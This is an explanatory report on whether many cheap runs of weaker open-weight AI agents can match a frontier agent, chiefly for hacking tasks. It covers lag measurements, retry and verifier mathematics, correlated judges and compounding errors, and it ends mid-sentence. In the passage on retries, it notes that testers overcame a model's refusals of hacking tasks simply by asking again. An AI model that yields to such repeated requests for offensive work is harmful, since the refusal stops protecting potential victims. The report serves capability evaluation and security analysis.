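# Whether many cheap, weaker AI agents can do the work of one frontier agent

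## The substitution argument and what counts as a match

Some companies that build large AI language models keep them on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. These are called closed models. Other companies publish a model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model. For example, the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a Chinese model, has its 2.8 trillion parameters available for download, along with the commands to start it. The model is far too large for a laptop, but anyone can rent machines that can hold it. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and in late 2026 the frontier models are closed.

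Both kinds can run as agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model then writes another. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the run ends. These budgets have become very large. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study led from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body. It allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per run, counting what the model read as well as its reasoning and answers. The usual published budget for one of its tests, a set of expert exam questions, is 64,000 tokens.

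### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. The most recent measurement is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, to put models released years apart on one scale.

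On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so the figure depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

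A lag in days is also a poor measure of how much weaker a model is. *How far behind is open-source AI? (2026)*, which applied the same method in June, notes that the result is the gap at a given level of capability and leaves out the distance to the best closed model of the day. In Raschka's scores, Kimi and Ergo are only 14 points apart, although the lag between them is about three months. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model in December, scored 368, which is 31 points above Kimi.

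The choice of index matters too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis scale, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026 when it accepted a plausible statistical tie, and six months when it required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

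Such figures may be too low. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public tests. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, and Raschka gives the same caution about his dates.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind the frontier in hacking, the skill that worries governments most, than they do in general. Epoch AI's collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, put the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, gives four months on short, separate tasks and nearly seven on a long simulated attack. Developers can also widen the gap. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before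 releasing the weights.

So three to seven months is a reasonable working range, but not a stable one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the gap moves in cycles. A closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next advance. By their measure, catching up has taken half as long in each era as in the one before.

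### Why the lag might matter, and the reply

The developer of a closed model can watch how customers use it, block some requests, ban an account or withdraw the model. These controls don't work reliably on an open-weight model because, as AISI explains, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Someone who wants to set an agent loose on other people's computers, or who does not want to supervise one, therefore has a reason to choose an open-weight model. If that model is some months behind the best closed models, the most harm such a user can do with it also lags by some months. Defenders have the stronger closed models in the meantime and can use this interval, which AISI calls preparation time, to find and repair weaknesses.

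The gap can be substantial even for the strongest open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The substitution argument rejects the assumption, made so far, that the model is what limits the user. A user can run many copies of a downloaded model, make repeated attempts and let the work continue for longer than an afternoon. A weaker agent that fails nine times in ten can still succeed if somebody runs it often enough and can recognise a success. The extra runs may also be cheap. At the list prices AISI used, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, or roughly seventy runs for the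 price of one. If more runs can make up for a weaker model, the lag does little more than cost a hostile user some money.

### Four ways to use more of a weaker model

"Using more" of a model covers several quite different arrangements, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

A user can run many copies of a model on the same task at once, with no contact between them. The single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, is the share of tasks that a model solves in one try. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. To benefit from coverage, the user needs a verifier, which is whatever judges the attempts, to pick out a correct one. Verifiers vary widely in quality. A program that checks mathematical proofs is almost never wrong, while a vote among the copies can select a mistake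 that many of them made.

Retries after failure work differently, because the agent starts the next attempt with some information about how the last one went. The amount of information matters. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers in a single run. Under one condition the agent learned only that the system had saved its answer, and under the other it learned whether the answer was correct. The second condition is realistic for code that can be checked with tests, but much less so for an open question that no one has answered yet. Retries also overcome refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

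Another option is a longer run, in which one agent keeps working on a larger token budget. A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, so a long run needs a way to condense its earlier turns. In the main experiments of McFadyen and colleagues, the model summarized those turns whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, then continued from the summary. The extra tokens let the agent take a single attempt further, and the user relies on it to keep making progress and notice its own mistakes.

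The last route is division of labour. Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller parts that separate model calls can handle, and an orchestrator is the agent or program that hands out the parts and combines the results. The most important factor here is the per-step error rate, the chance that an agent gets one step of a longer task wrong. A weak model may be fairly reliable on small steps, but a person or an agent has to work out how to split the task, and for some tasks that is most of the difficulty.

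In practice people mix these routes. Which of them could help depends on why the weaker agent fails, and that is often unclear. In one of AISI's tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the hacking skill for that step or been unable to sustain a long plan, and that a trace of this kind is consistent with either. If planning was the problem, an orchestrator that keeps track of the plan might carry the model further. But if the model lacked the skill, the step may be a blind spot, a task on which a model has no chance, or almost none, of producing a correct attempt. In that case, running seventy copies with the same blind spot would not help, because they would all fail.

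### What "matching" can mean

People who disagree about substitution are sometimes answering different questions. A note on metrics by METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, helps to separate those questions. METR describes an agent by a curve that shows its score as a function of the money, tokens or time spent on it. METR draws these curves mainly to compare agents with people, but they work just as well for comparing two agents. Let W(x) be the weaker agent's score at spending x, and F(x) the frontier agent's score.

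The most generous standard is equal success at any cost. If the frontier agent reaches a target score T, the weaker agent matches it when W(x) ≥ T for some x, however large. METR points out that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score.

Much of the dispute is about how the two models' curves differ. If the better model needs a tenth of the spending for every score, the curves have the same shape, with one shifted along the spending axis, and a user of the weaker model can always catch up by paying ten times as much. If the weaker model's curve instead flattens out below T, it won't reach T on any budget. METR sees some reason to believe that the second case is closer to the truth, and that new models can reach certain scores that would have been almost impossible for an earlier model at any level of spending.

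Equal cost is a stricter standard, which requires W(x) ≥ F(x) for the same amount of money x. For tasks with a clear right answer, METR divides the cost of one attempt by its probability of success, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer if retries are independent. In an invented example, a $1 attempt that succeeds one time in twenty costs $20 per success, as does a $15 attempt that succeeds three times in four. If the cheap model's chance of success falls to one in 2,000, its cost per success rises to $2,000, and if the chance is zero, the measure is undefined. METR adds that the spending should ideally include every cost, not just that of running the model. This counts against the cheap model in the first case, because someone or something has to check, on average, nineteen failures for each success.

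If x is measured in hours, the comparison is at equal time. This standard favors parallel copies, which cost more but don't take longer, over retries and longer runs, which do. It is the right standard whenever there is a deadline. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had built working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Such an exploit loses much of its value once the update ships.

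Equal reliability is a separate requirement. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measure a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes at a given success rate. When they raised the rate from 50% to 80%, the horizons became roughly five times shorter. A weaker agent could therefore match a frontier agent's 50% horizon with retries and still be much less reliable on its first attempt. Whether that matters to a user depends on the consequences of failure. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a failed attack there only uses up tokens, while a real intruder may not get a second try.

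METR suggests counting reliability in "nines", with the formula −log₁₀(1 − p) for a success rate p, so that 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3. The choice of scale can determine whether weaker models appear to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on a constant budget with models whose training budget grows exponentially, and proves that the gap between them eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit. This applies to percentage scores but not to a count of nines, which has no upper limit and on which the frontier models keep their lead.

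They illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right more often. As all the models approach 100% accuracy, this engineer has less and less reason to pay for the best one. The other wants to delegate ever longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting from stronger models. The theorem concerns training budgets and does not cover running many copies, but the same warning applies there. Two agents can look equal on a percentage scale simply because both are near the top of it.

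The last kind of match is equal reach, meaning success on the hardest tasks that the frontier agent can do. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Two agents can have the same average score but different reach, because the weaker one may make up on easy tasks, by retrying, what it loses on hard ones. An equal average is good enough for someone who wants routine work done cheaply, but the hard tasks matter most to someone worried about what a hostile user could newly do.

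Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE argues that cheap models can replace frontier models in finding software flaws, given the right system around them. The MAKER paper takes a similar view of long tasks. Its method cuts a task into very small steps and has several model calls vote on each one. McFadyen and colleagues lean toward the opposite view. In their tests, newer models usually scored higher than older ones on the same large budget because they solved harder tasks and were more reliable.

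## What probability theory says about retries and compounding errors

Suppose that an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, which is the coverage for this task, is therefore:

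coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that fails nine times in ten reaches 65% coverage with ten attempts, 90% with 22 and 99% with 44. When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, 95% coverage takes about 3/p attempts, or roughly 3,000 for a task that the agent solves one time in a thousand. For any p above zero, enough attempts will bring coverage as close to 100% as the user wants, which is the mathematical basis of the substitution argument.

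### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The formula holds for one task, so putting in a published pass@1, which is an average over many tasks, overestimates coverage. For example, one agent might solve each of two tasks half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but after ten attempts per task the first agent has a coverage of 99.9% and the second is still at 50%.

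Real sets of tasks fall in between. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open-weight model, has an average success rate of 27% on problems from a mathematics test. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured success rates on individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

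How slowly coverage grows depends on how many tasks have a success rate p close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts then leave 9% unsolved, compared with 0.1% if every task had p = 0.5, and halving the unsolved share always requires about twice as many total attempts. Iyengar proves more generally that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α−1), the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). At α = 1/2, where more tasks have success rates near zero, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. The first few retries therefore mostly solve tasks on which the agent was inconsistent, leaving later retries for tasks it hardly ever solves.

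### Blind spots as a floor

Some tasks may have no chance at all. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, separate these from the merely difficult ones. Let q be the agent's success rate on a task drawn at random. The expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − q)ᵏ, and their Lemma 2 splits this average in two:

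unsolved share = B + Rₖ

B is the probability that q is exactly zero. On those tasks (1 − q)ᵏ equals 1 for every k, so B doesn't shrink as k grows. Rₖ comes from tasks that the agent has some chance of solving but hasn't solved yet, and it falls to zero as k grows. Coverage therefore tends to 1 − B. If the frontier agent scores higher than that, the weaker agent's curve levels off below the frontier agent's score, as METR suspects.

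In principle, q may never be exactly zero. A language model chooses each token at random from a distribution that gives nearly every token some probability, so it can produce almost any text. But a one-in-a-billion chance of success is as useless to the user as no chance, and experiments cannot distinguish the two. After k failures and no successes, any p below about 3/k is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. Sunkaraneni and colleagues similarly warn that the unsolved share at a finite k is only an upper limit on B, even when the curve looks flat. Their own curve looked flat on software repairs, where doubling the attempts from eight to sixteen raised coverage by 0.2 points.

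Mixing several weaker models can lower the floor, because B then counts only the tasks that none of them has any chance of solving. The second model must be able to solve something that the first cannot, though. Iyengar shows that, with a limited budget, moving some attempts to a second model helps only if that model does better on the tasks the first one is still failing. This condition can be hard to meet because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual mathematics problems have a correlation of 0.80, and both models succeed less than 5% of the time on 38 of the 128 problems.

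### The selection ceiling

Coverage counts correct answers even when nobody can identify them. In *DIANOIA*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) express the success rate of any system that selects among candidate answers as coverage multiplied by the chance of selecting a correct answer when there is one. That chance depends on the verifier, and Iyengar's Proposition 1 gives an exact formula for the product.

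Let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The system submits one of the accepted answers at random. This is equivalent to going through the attempts in random order and stopping at the first accepted answer. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability tp and a wrong answer with probability f(1 − p), and otherwise the search continues. Write a for the total acceptance rate, tp + f(1 − p). The verifier accepts at least one of k answers with probability 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ, and an accepted answer is correct with probability tp/a. Multiplying the two gives:

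success after k attempts = (tp/a) × [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ]

As k grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the probability of success approaches tp/(tp + f(1 − p)). More attempts cannot raise it above this limit, even on a task the agent can solve.

Suppose a weaker agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.3, a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, and a frontier agent succeeds 85% of the time in one attempt. If the verifier also accepts 10% of wrong answers, the ceiling on the weaker agent's success rate is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79, so it can't reach 0.85 however many times it retries. If the verifier accepts only 2% of wrong answers, the ceiling rises to 0.95, and seven attempts give a success rate of 0.86, just above the frontier agent's. A perfect verifier would reduce the attempts needed only from seven to six, so the verifier's false acceptances account for almost all of the lost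 performance.

The odds that an accepted answer is correct are the agent's own odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the verifier's ratio t/f. For an agent with p = 0.3, getting accepted answers to 85% accuracy requires a t/f of at least 13, so a verifier with t = 0.9 can accept at most 6.8% of wrong answers. For an agent with p = 0.03, the same target lowers that limit to about 0.5%. Weaker agents therefore need better verifiers, and the requirement is strictest on hard tasks, where p is lowest.

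The ceiling depends only on the ratio, so a strict verifier can reject half of the correct answers without lowering the ceiling, as long as it rejects wrong answers at a sufficiently higher rate. The user then needs more attempts, which suits cheap models if the budget allows many. With a single attempt, a strict verifier can only lose correct answers.

Iyengar also shows that a faulty verifier is hard to notice at first. The shortfall compared with a verifier that makes no false acceptances is at most k times the average false-accept rate, so results at small k look nearly as good as they would without those errors, and the ceiling becomes apparent only as k grows. The false-accept rate f also depends on the model being checked. With a fixed set of code tests, Iyengar found that it ranged from 1.5% for a weak model to 31% for a much stronger one, whose mistakes were presumably more plausible.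 This difference slightly favors the weaker agent, but a user who measures f on one model and then switches to another may badly overestimate or underestimate it.

Some systems submit the highest-scoring answer instead of choosing among all the accepted ones. The ceiling is then the share of correct answers at the top of the score range. This share can be higher than the share among all accepted answers, or lower if a few wrong answers earn the best scores.

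Extra attempts cannot make up for missing information about which answer is right. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which an agent produces each of M possible answers equally often, and all but one are correct. The attempts follow the same distribution whichever answer is wrong, so no amount of sampling can identify the wrong one. The selector needs other evidence, such as the result of a test.

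### When more votes make matters worse

A user without a good verifier may try to build one from many poor ones. The classical argument for doing so is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters choose independently between two options, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 73% with nine, and about 98% with 101. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

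The assumption that agents err independently is the weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned to think in the same way. Copies of one language model share all of their training, and different models share much of it.

A standard formula from survey statistics measures the loss. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the average of j votes has a variance 1 + (j − 1)φ times as large as it would have with independent votes. The j votes are therefore worth only this many independent ones:

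effective votes = j / (1 + (j − 1)φ)

The effective number of independent voters stays below 1/φ, where φ is the average correlation between voters' errors, no matter how many voters join. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones and puts the limit at about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, practically the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

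Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so part of the "error" may be a matter of opinion, and the correlation could be lower on questions with a definite answer. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten mostly open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Switching model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. According to Yang and colleagues, if a reviewer is wrong with probability ε and the reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, adding reviewers cannot bring the error below ερ. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4, this minimum is 8%.

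Extra votes can lower a group's accuracy, not just fail to raise it. Lecture slides by Dietrich, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, give an example. Half of the problems are easy, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.99. The other half are deceptive, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.49. The average voter is right 74% of the time, well above one half. A small group does about as well as one voter. A very large group is always right on the easy problems and always wrong on the deceptive ones, so its success rate falls to 50%.

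When models judge answers and the user can run many attempts, Iyengar's Proposition 2 gives the exact condition under which a majority vote of judge calls lowers the selection ceiling relative to a single call. Let T₁ and F₁ be the rates at which one judge call accepts correct and wrong answers, and Tⱼ and Fⱼ the rates for a majority of j calls. The vote lowers the ceiling if and only if Fⱼ/F₁ > Tⱼ/T₁, meaning that it multiplies the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate.

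Suppose each call has a 75% chance of accepting a deceptive wrong answer and a 5% chance of accepting any other wrong answer, and that 60% of wrong answers are deceptive. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because it always accepts the deceptive ones. If every call accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%, voting doesn't increase the share of correct answers accepted, so for an agent with p = 0.4 the ceiling drops from 0.56 to 0.50. If each call instead has a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer, the large panel accepts all of them, and the same agent's ceiling rises from 0.46 to 0.53. Iyengar found both effects with real judges, with nine calls lowering the ceiling on most problems in one mathematics test and raising it on most problems in a science test.

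### Errors over many steps

The formulas so far treat an attempt as a single event, but an agent's task usually has many steps, and a small difference in per-step accuracy can become a large difference in the chance of finishing. Suppose the weaker agent gets each step right with probability 0.98, the frontier agent does so with probability 0.998, and any wrong step ruins the attempt. Their chances of completing n steps are then 0.98ⁿ and 0.998ⁿ. For 200 steps, the weaker agent's chance is 1.8% and the frontier agent's is 67%.

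The weaker agent needs about 63 attempts to match one attempt by the frontier agent, assuming that a perfect verifier picks out the success. This figure comes from solving 1 − (1 − 0.018)ᵏ = 0.67 for k, where 0.018 is the weaker agent's success rate per attempt and 0.67 is the frontier agent's.

| Steps | Weaker agent, one attempt | Frontier agent, one attempt | Weaker attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
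| 50 | 36% | 90% | 6 |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 12 |
| 200 | 1.8% | 67% | 63 |
| 400 | 0.03% | 45% | about 1,900 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 600 million | 14% | about 86 million |

For long tasks of n steps, the number of attempts grows roughly like (0.998/0.98)ⁿ, so doubling the length roughly squares that number. With AISI's price ratio of about seventy to one, the weaker agent in this example would roughly break even at 200 steps and be far too expensive at 400. If the cheap model became ten times cheaper still, the break-even length would increase by only about a hundred steps.

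The calculation assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that any error makes the whole task fail. It also assumes a tenfold gap in error rates.

### Half-lives and the size of the gap

There is some evidence that agents behave roughly like this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) reanalysed METR's tests of agents on tasks of different lengths. He found that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person fitted the data about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Under this model, an agent completes a task of human length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ/h), where h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon.

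If an agent's chance of failing per unit of time stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, though the 80% horizons METR measured are somewhat shorter than that. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Ord took this model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

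The half-life can also be used to estimate the gap implied by the lag of open-weight models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the paper by Kwa, West and colleagues, puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 207 days. At that pace, the tenfold gap in the example represents almost two years of progress. A lag of seven months, the upper end of the range for open-weight models, represents about one doubling, or a twofold gap.

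The weaker agent then compares much better. On a task that the frontier agent completes half the time, an agent with half its half-life succeeds one time in four and needs three attempts, with a perfect checker, to match it. If horizons double twice as fast, the same lag leaves the weaker agent with a quarter of the frontier agent's half-life, so it succeeds one time in sixteen and needs eleven attempts. These figures assume that a lag measured on general tests carries over to long tasks, and that an agent is equally likely to succeed at all tasks of a given length. The second assumption is doubtful, for the same reason that average pass@1 is misleading.

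It is now disputed whether the hazard, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute, is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis that it is, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for how the hazard changes. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it declines. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If these estimates are right, agents would do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

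If this curve described every individual task, the case for retries would be much stronger. Suppose the frontier agent's 50% horizon is ten times the weaker agent's, and the task is at the frontier agent's horizon. Under a constant hazard, the weaker agent succeeds about one time in a thousand and needs about 710 attempts to match the frontier agent's 50% chance of success. With a Weibull parameter of 0.6, it succeeds 6% of the time and needs eleven attempts.

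But a declining curve can also come from mixing tasks of unequal difficulty, as Ord noted in 2025. Most attempts at difficult tasks fail early, so the attempts still running are disproportionately at easy tasks, and the hazard seems to fall even if it is constant within every task. In the extreme case, the 6% would consist of tasks that the weaker agent always solves, and retries would add nothing. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot distinguish between these explanations. Many such curves fit a falling, constant or rising hazard equally well, depending on how much the tasks differ.

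Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If each task has a constant hazard of its own, the chance that two runs both succeed at a given length should equal the chance that one run succeeds at twice that length. Zhao tested this on METR's public data and found no evidence that hazards decline within tasks. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the results depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. The method needs several assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and the rise may only mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Even so, it would be unwise to count on the eleven attempts. Retries achieve little on a task where the runs nearly always agree, and Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian,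 who found that an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

### Recovery and runs that go off course

An error is fatal only if the agent doesn't repair it. If the agent repairs a fraction c of its errors, the fatal error rate per step falls from e to (1 − c)e. A weaker agent that makes an error on 2% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them does as well as a frontier agent that errs on 0.2% and repairs none. If the weaker agent repairs only half, its chance of completing 200 steps rises from 1.8% to 13%, and the number of attempts it needs to match one attempt by that frontier agent falls from 63 to eight. If both agents repair half their errors, the weaker one needs twelve attempts.

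Retrying single steps helps even more, if something can check each step. With a perfect check and one retry, a step fails only when both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.02², or 0.0004. The weaker agent then completes all 200 steps 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the frontier agent, with only about 2% more work than without retries. Voting at each step is meant to achieve the same effect without a perfect check.

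How much recovery is possible depends heavily on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, reports that success falls roughly geometrically as tasks get longer. Across its three controlled families of tasks, success fell fastest, even for the largest models, in one where a single misapplied edit invalidates everything after it. The structure of the task mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Models seem to be getting better at recovery. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of an old GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes, while the old one tended to repeat the action that had failed.

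Errors within a run are probably not independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues describe self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make errors when it can see its own earlier ones. They attributed about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in three sets of agent tasks to a similar effect, though they acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct is subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that the assumption that errors compound independently is a useful starting point but not an established law, and that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

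This clustering partly helps the weaker agent, because at the same average error rate, concentrating errors in a few runs leaves more runs with no errors. It also favours restarting from a clean record over continuing a run that has gone wrong, which is a reason to expect parallel copies and long runs to behave differently.

### A combined bound

Sunkaraneni and colleagues bring blind spots, sampling, selection and length together in one inequality. In their scheme, the agent proposes k candidate actions at each step. Critics then examine every candidate m times, and a single rejection removes it. The survivors meet in pairs, a comparator votes v times on which of the two is better, and the candidate with the most pairwise wins becomes the next step. For a task of at most L steps, the probability of failure obeys:

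failure ≤ L × [B + Rₖ + k² · exp(−βm − 2vσ²)]

B is now the blind-spot floor at the worst step the agent might reach, which is the chance that the agent cannot propose any useful action there. Sampling more candidates, judging them more or spending more money does not change B. Rₖ is the sampling error, the chance that a useful action was possible but did not appear among the k candidates. If every proposal has at least a chance α of being useful, Rₖ is at most (1 − α)ᵏ.

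The last term is the selection error. Here β is the smallest chance that a critic rejects a bad action, and the comparator prefers a good action to a bad one with probability at least 1/2 + σ. The term falls exponentially as the critics and the comparator are run more times, so even a small σ is enough with sufficient repetition. The factor k² appears because each extra candidate adds more pairs in which a bad action might win.

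The factor L comes from adding up the chances of failure at each step. This makes the bound conservative, but it holds even if the steps are not independent. The error rate may depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, including the agent's own mistakes, as long as it stays below the limit at every step the agent reaches.

To match the frontier agent's 67% over 200 steps, the bracketed expression has to stay below 0.33/200, or 0.00165. Suppose there are no blind spots and a proposal is useful with probability 0.98. Two candidates then reduce the sampling error to 0.0004. If critics catch half of all bad actions and a comparator is right 70% of the time, ten critic calls per candidate and 39 comparator votes reduce the selection error to about 0.0012. That makes 61 model calls per step, or about 12,200 for the whole task. The 63 complete attempts would take up to 12,600 steps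 and require a perfect final check, while this scheme can use mediocre judges.

The selection term assumes that the repeated judgments are independent once the candidates are fixed, and that β and σ hold for every bad action. The evidence on correlated errors makes these assumptions doubtful. If the critics always accept one kind of bad step, β is zero, and if the comparator also prefers that step to good ones, more votes make the mistake more likely to be selected. The original form of the bound also requires critics that never reject a good action. If a critic does so with probability γ, the bracket gains a term mγ, so repeating the criticism eventually does more harm than good.

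A task may still lack these judges even when the finished work is easy to check. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show this with a logic puzzle in which the player sets switches on or off until a circuit gives the right output. Anyone can quickly check a complete setting, but deciding whether a partial one can still lead to a solution is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Similarly, an attacker can tell whether a finished exploit works without knowing which earlier steps were dead ends.

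Blind spots also do more damage in longer tasks. If B is 0.5% at each of 200 steps, the bound on the failure rate reaches 100%, so it is uninformative. The true failure rate could be lower, since the bound adds up worst cases. But even if blind spots occur independently, an agent with perfect judges and unlimited samples would complete the task only 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, just over half the frontier agent's rate.

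## Experiments with repeated independent attempts

### Thousands of tries at one problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how many more problems weak models could solve through retries alone. They let models make up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. The most striking result came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues (reports of faults in software) from the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent gets the report and a copy of the code, and its repair counts if it passes the project's unit tests, small programs that check how the code behaves. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The single-attempt record at the time was 43%, held by a system that combined two closed models,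 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This is good early evidence for the substitution argument, but coverage grew much more slowly than a success rate of 15.9% might suggest. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of solving every issue, five attempts would have given 58% coverage, rather than the actual 29.6%.

At the prices of the time, one attempt at an issue cost $0.0072 with DeepSeek, $0.13 with GPT-4o and $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When all three models used the same agent software, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved more issues than one Claude attempt (29.6% against 26.7%) for about a fifth of the money. Reaching 56% took 250 DeepSeek attempts per issue, which cost $1.80, more than ten times the price of one Claude attempt.

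The same unit tests were used to identify DeepSeek's successes and to score them. This gave DeepSeek a perfect verifier, while the system with the 43% record had to submit its answer without seeing the scoring tests. A developer fixing a new bug usually has no test for the fix until somebody writes one.

Brown and colleagues found rising coverage on mathematics and programming problems too. On a chart with a logarithmic axis for the number of attempts, models from the same family traced S-curves with similar slopes, with the weaker model's curve further to the right. This is the more favorable of METR's two cases, since the user of the weaker model can catch up by paying for a fixed multiple of the attempts. A simple formula described most of the curves:

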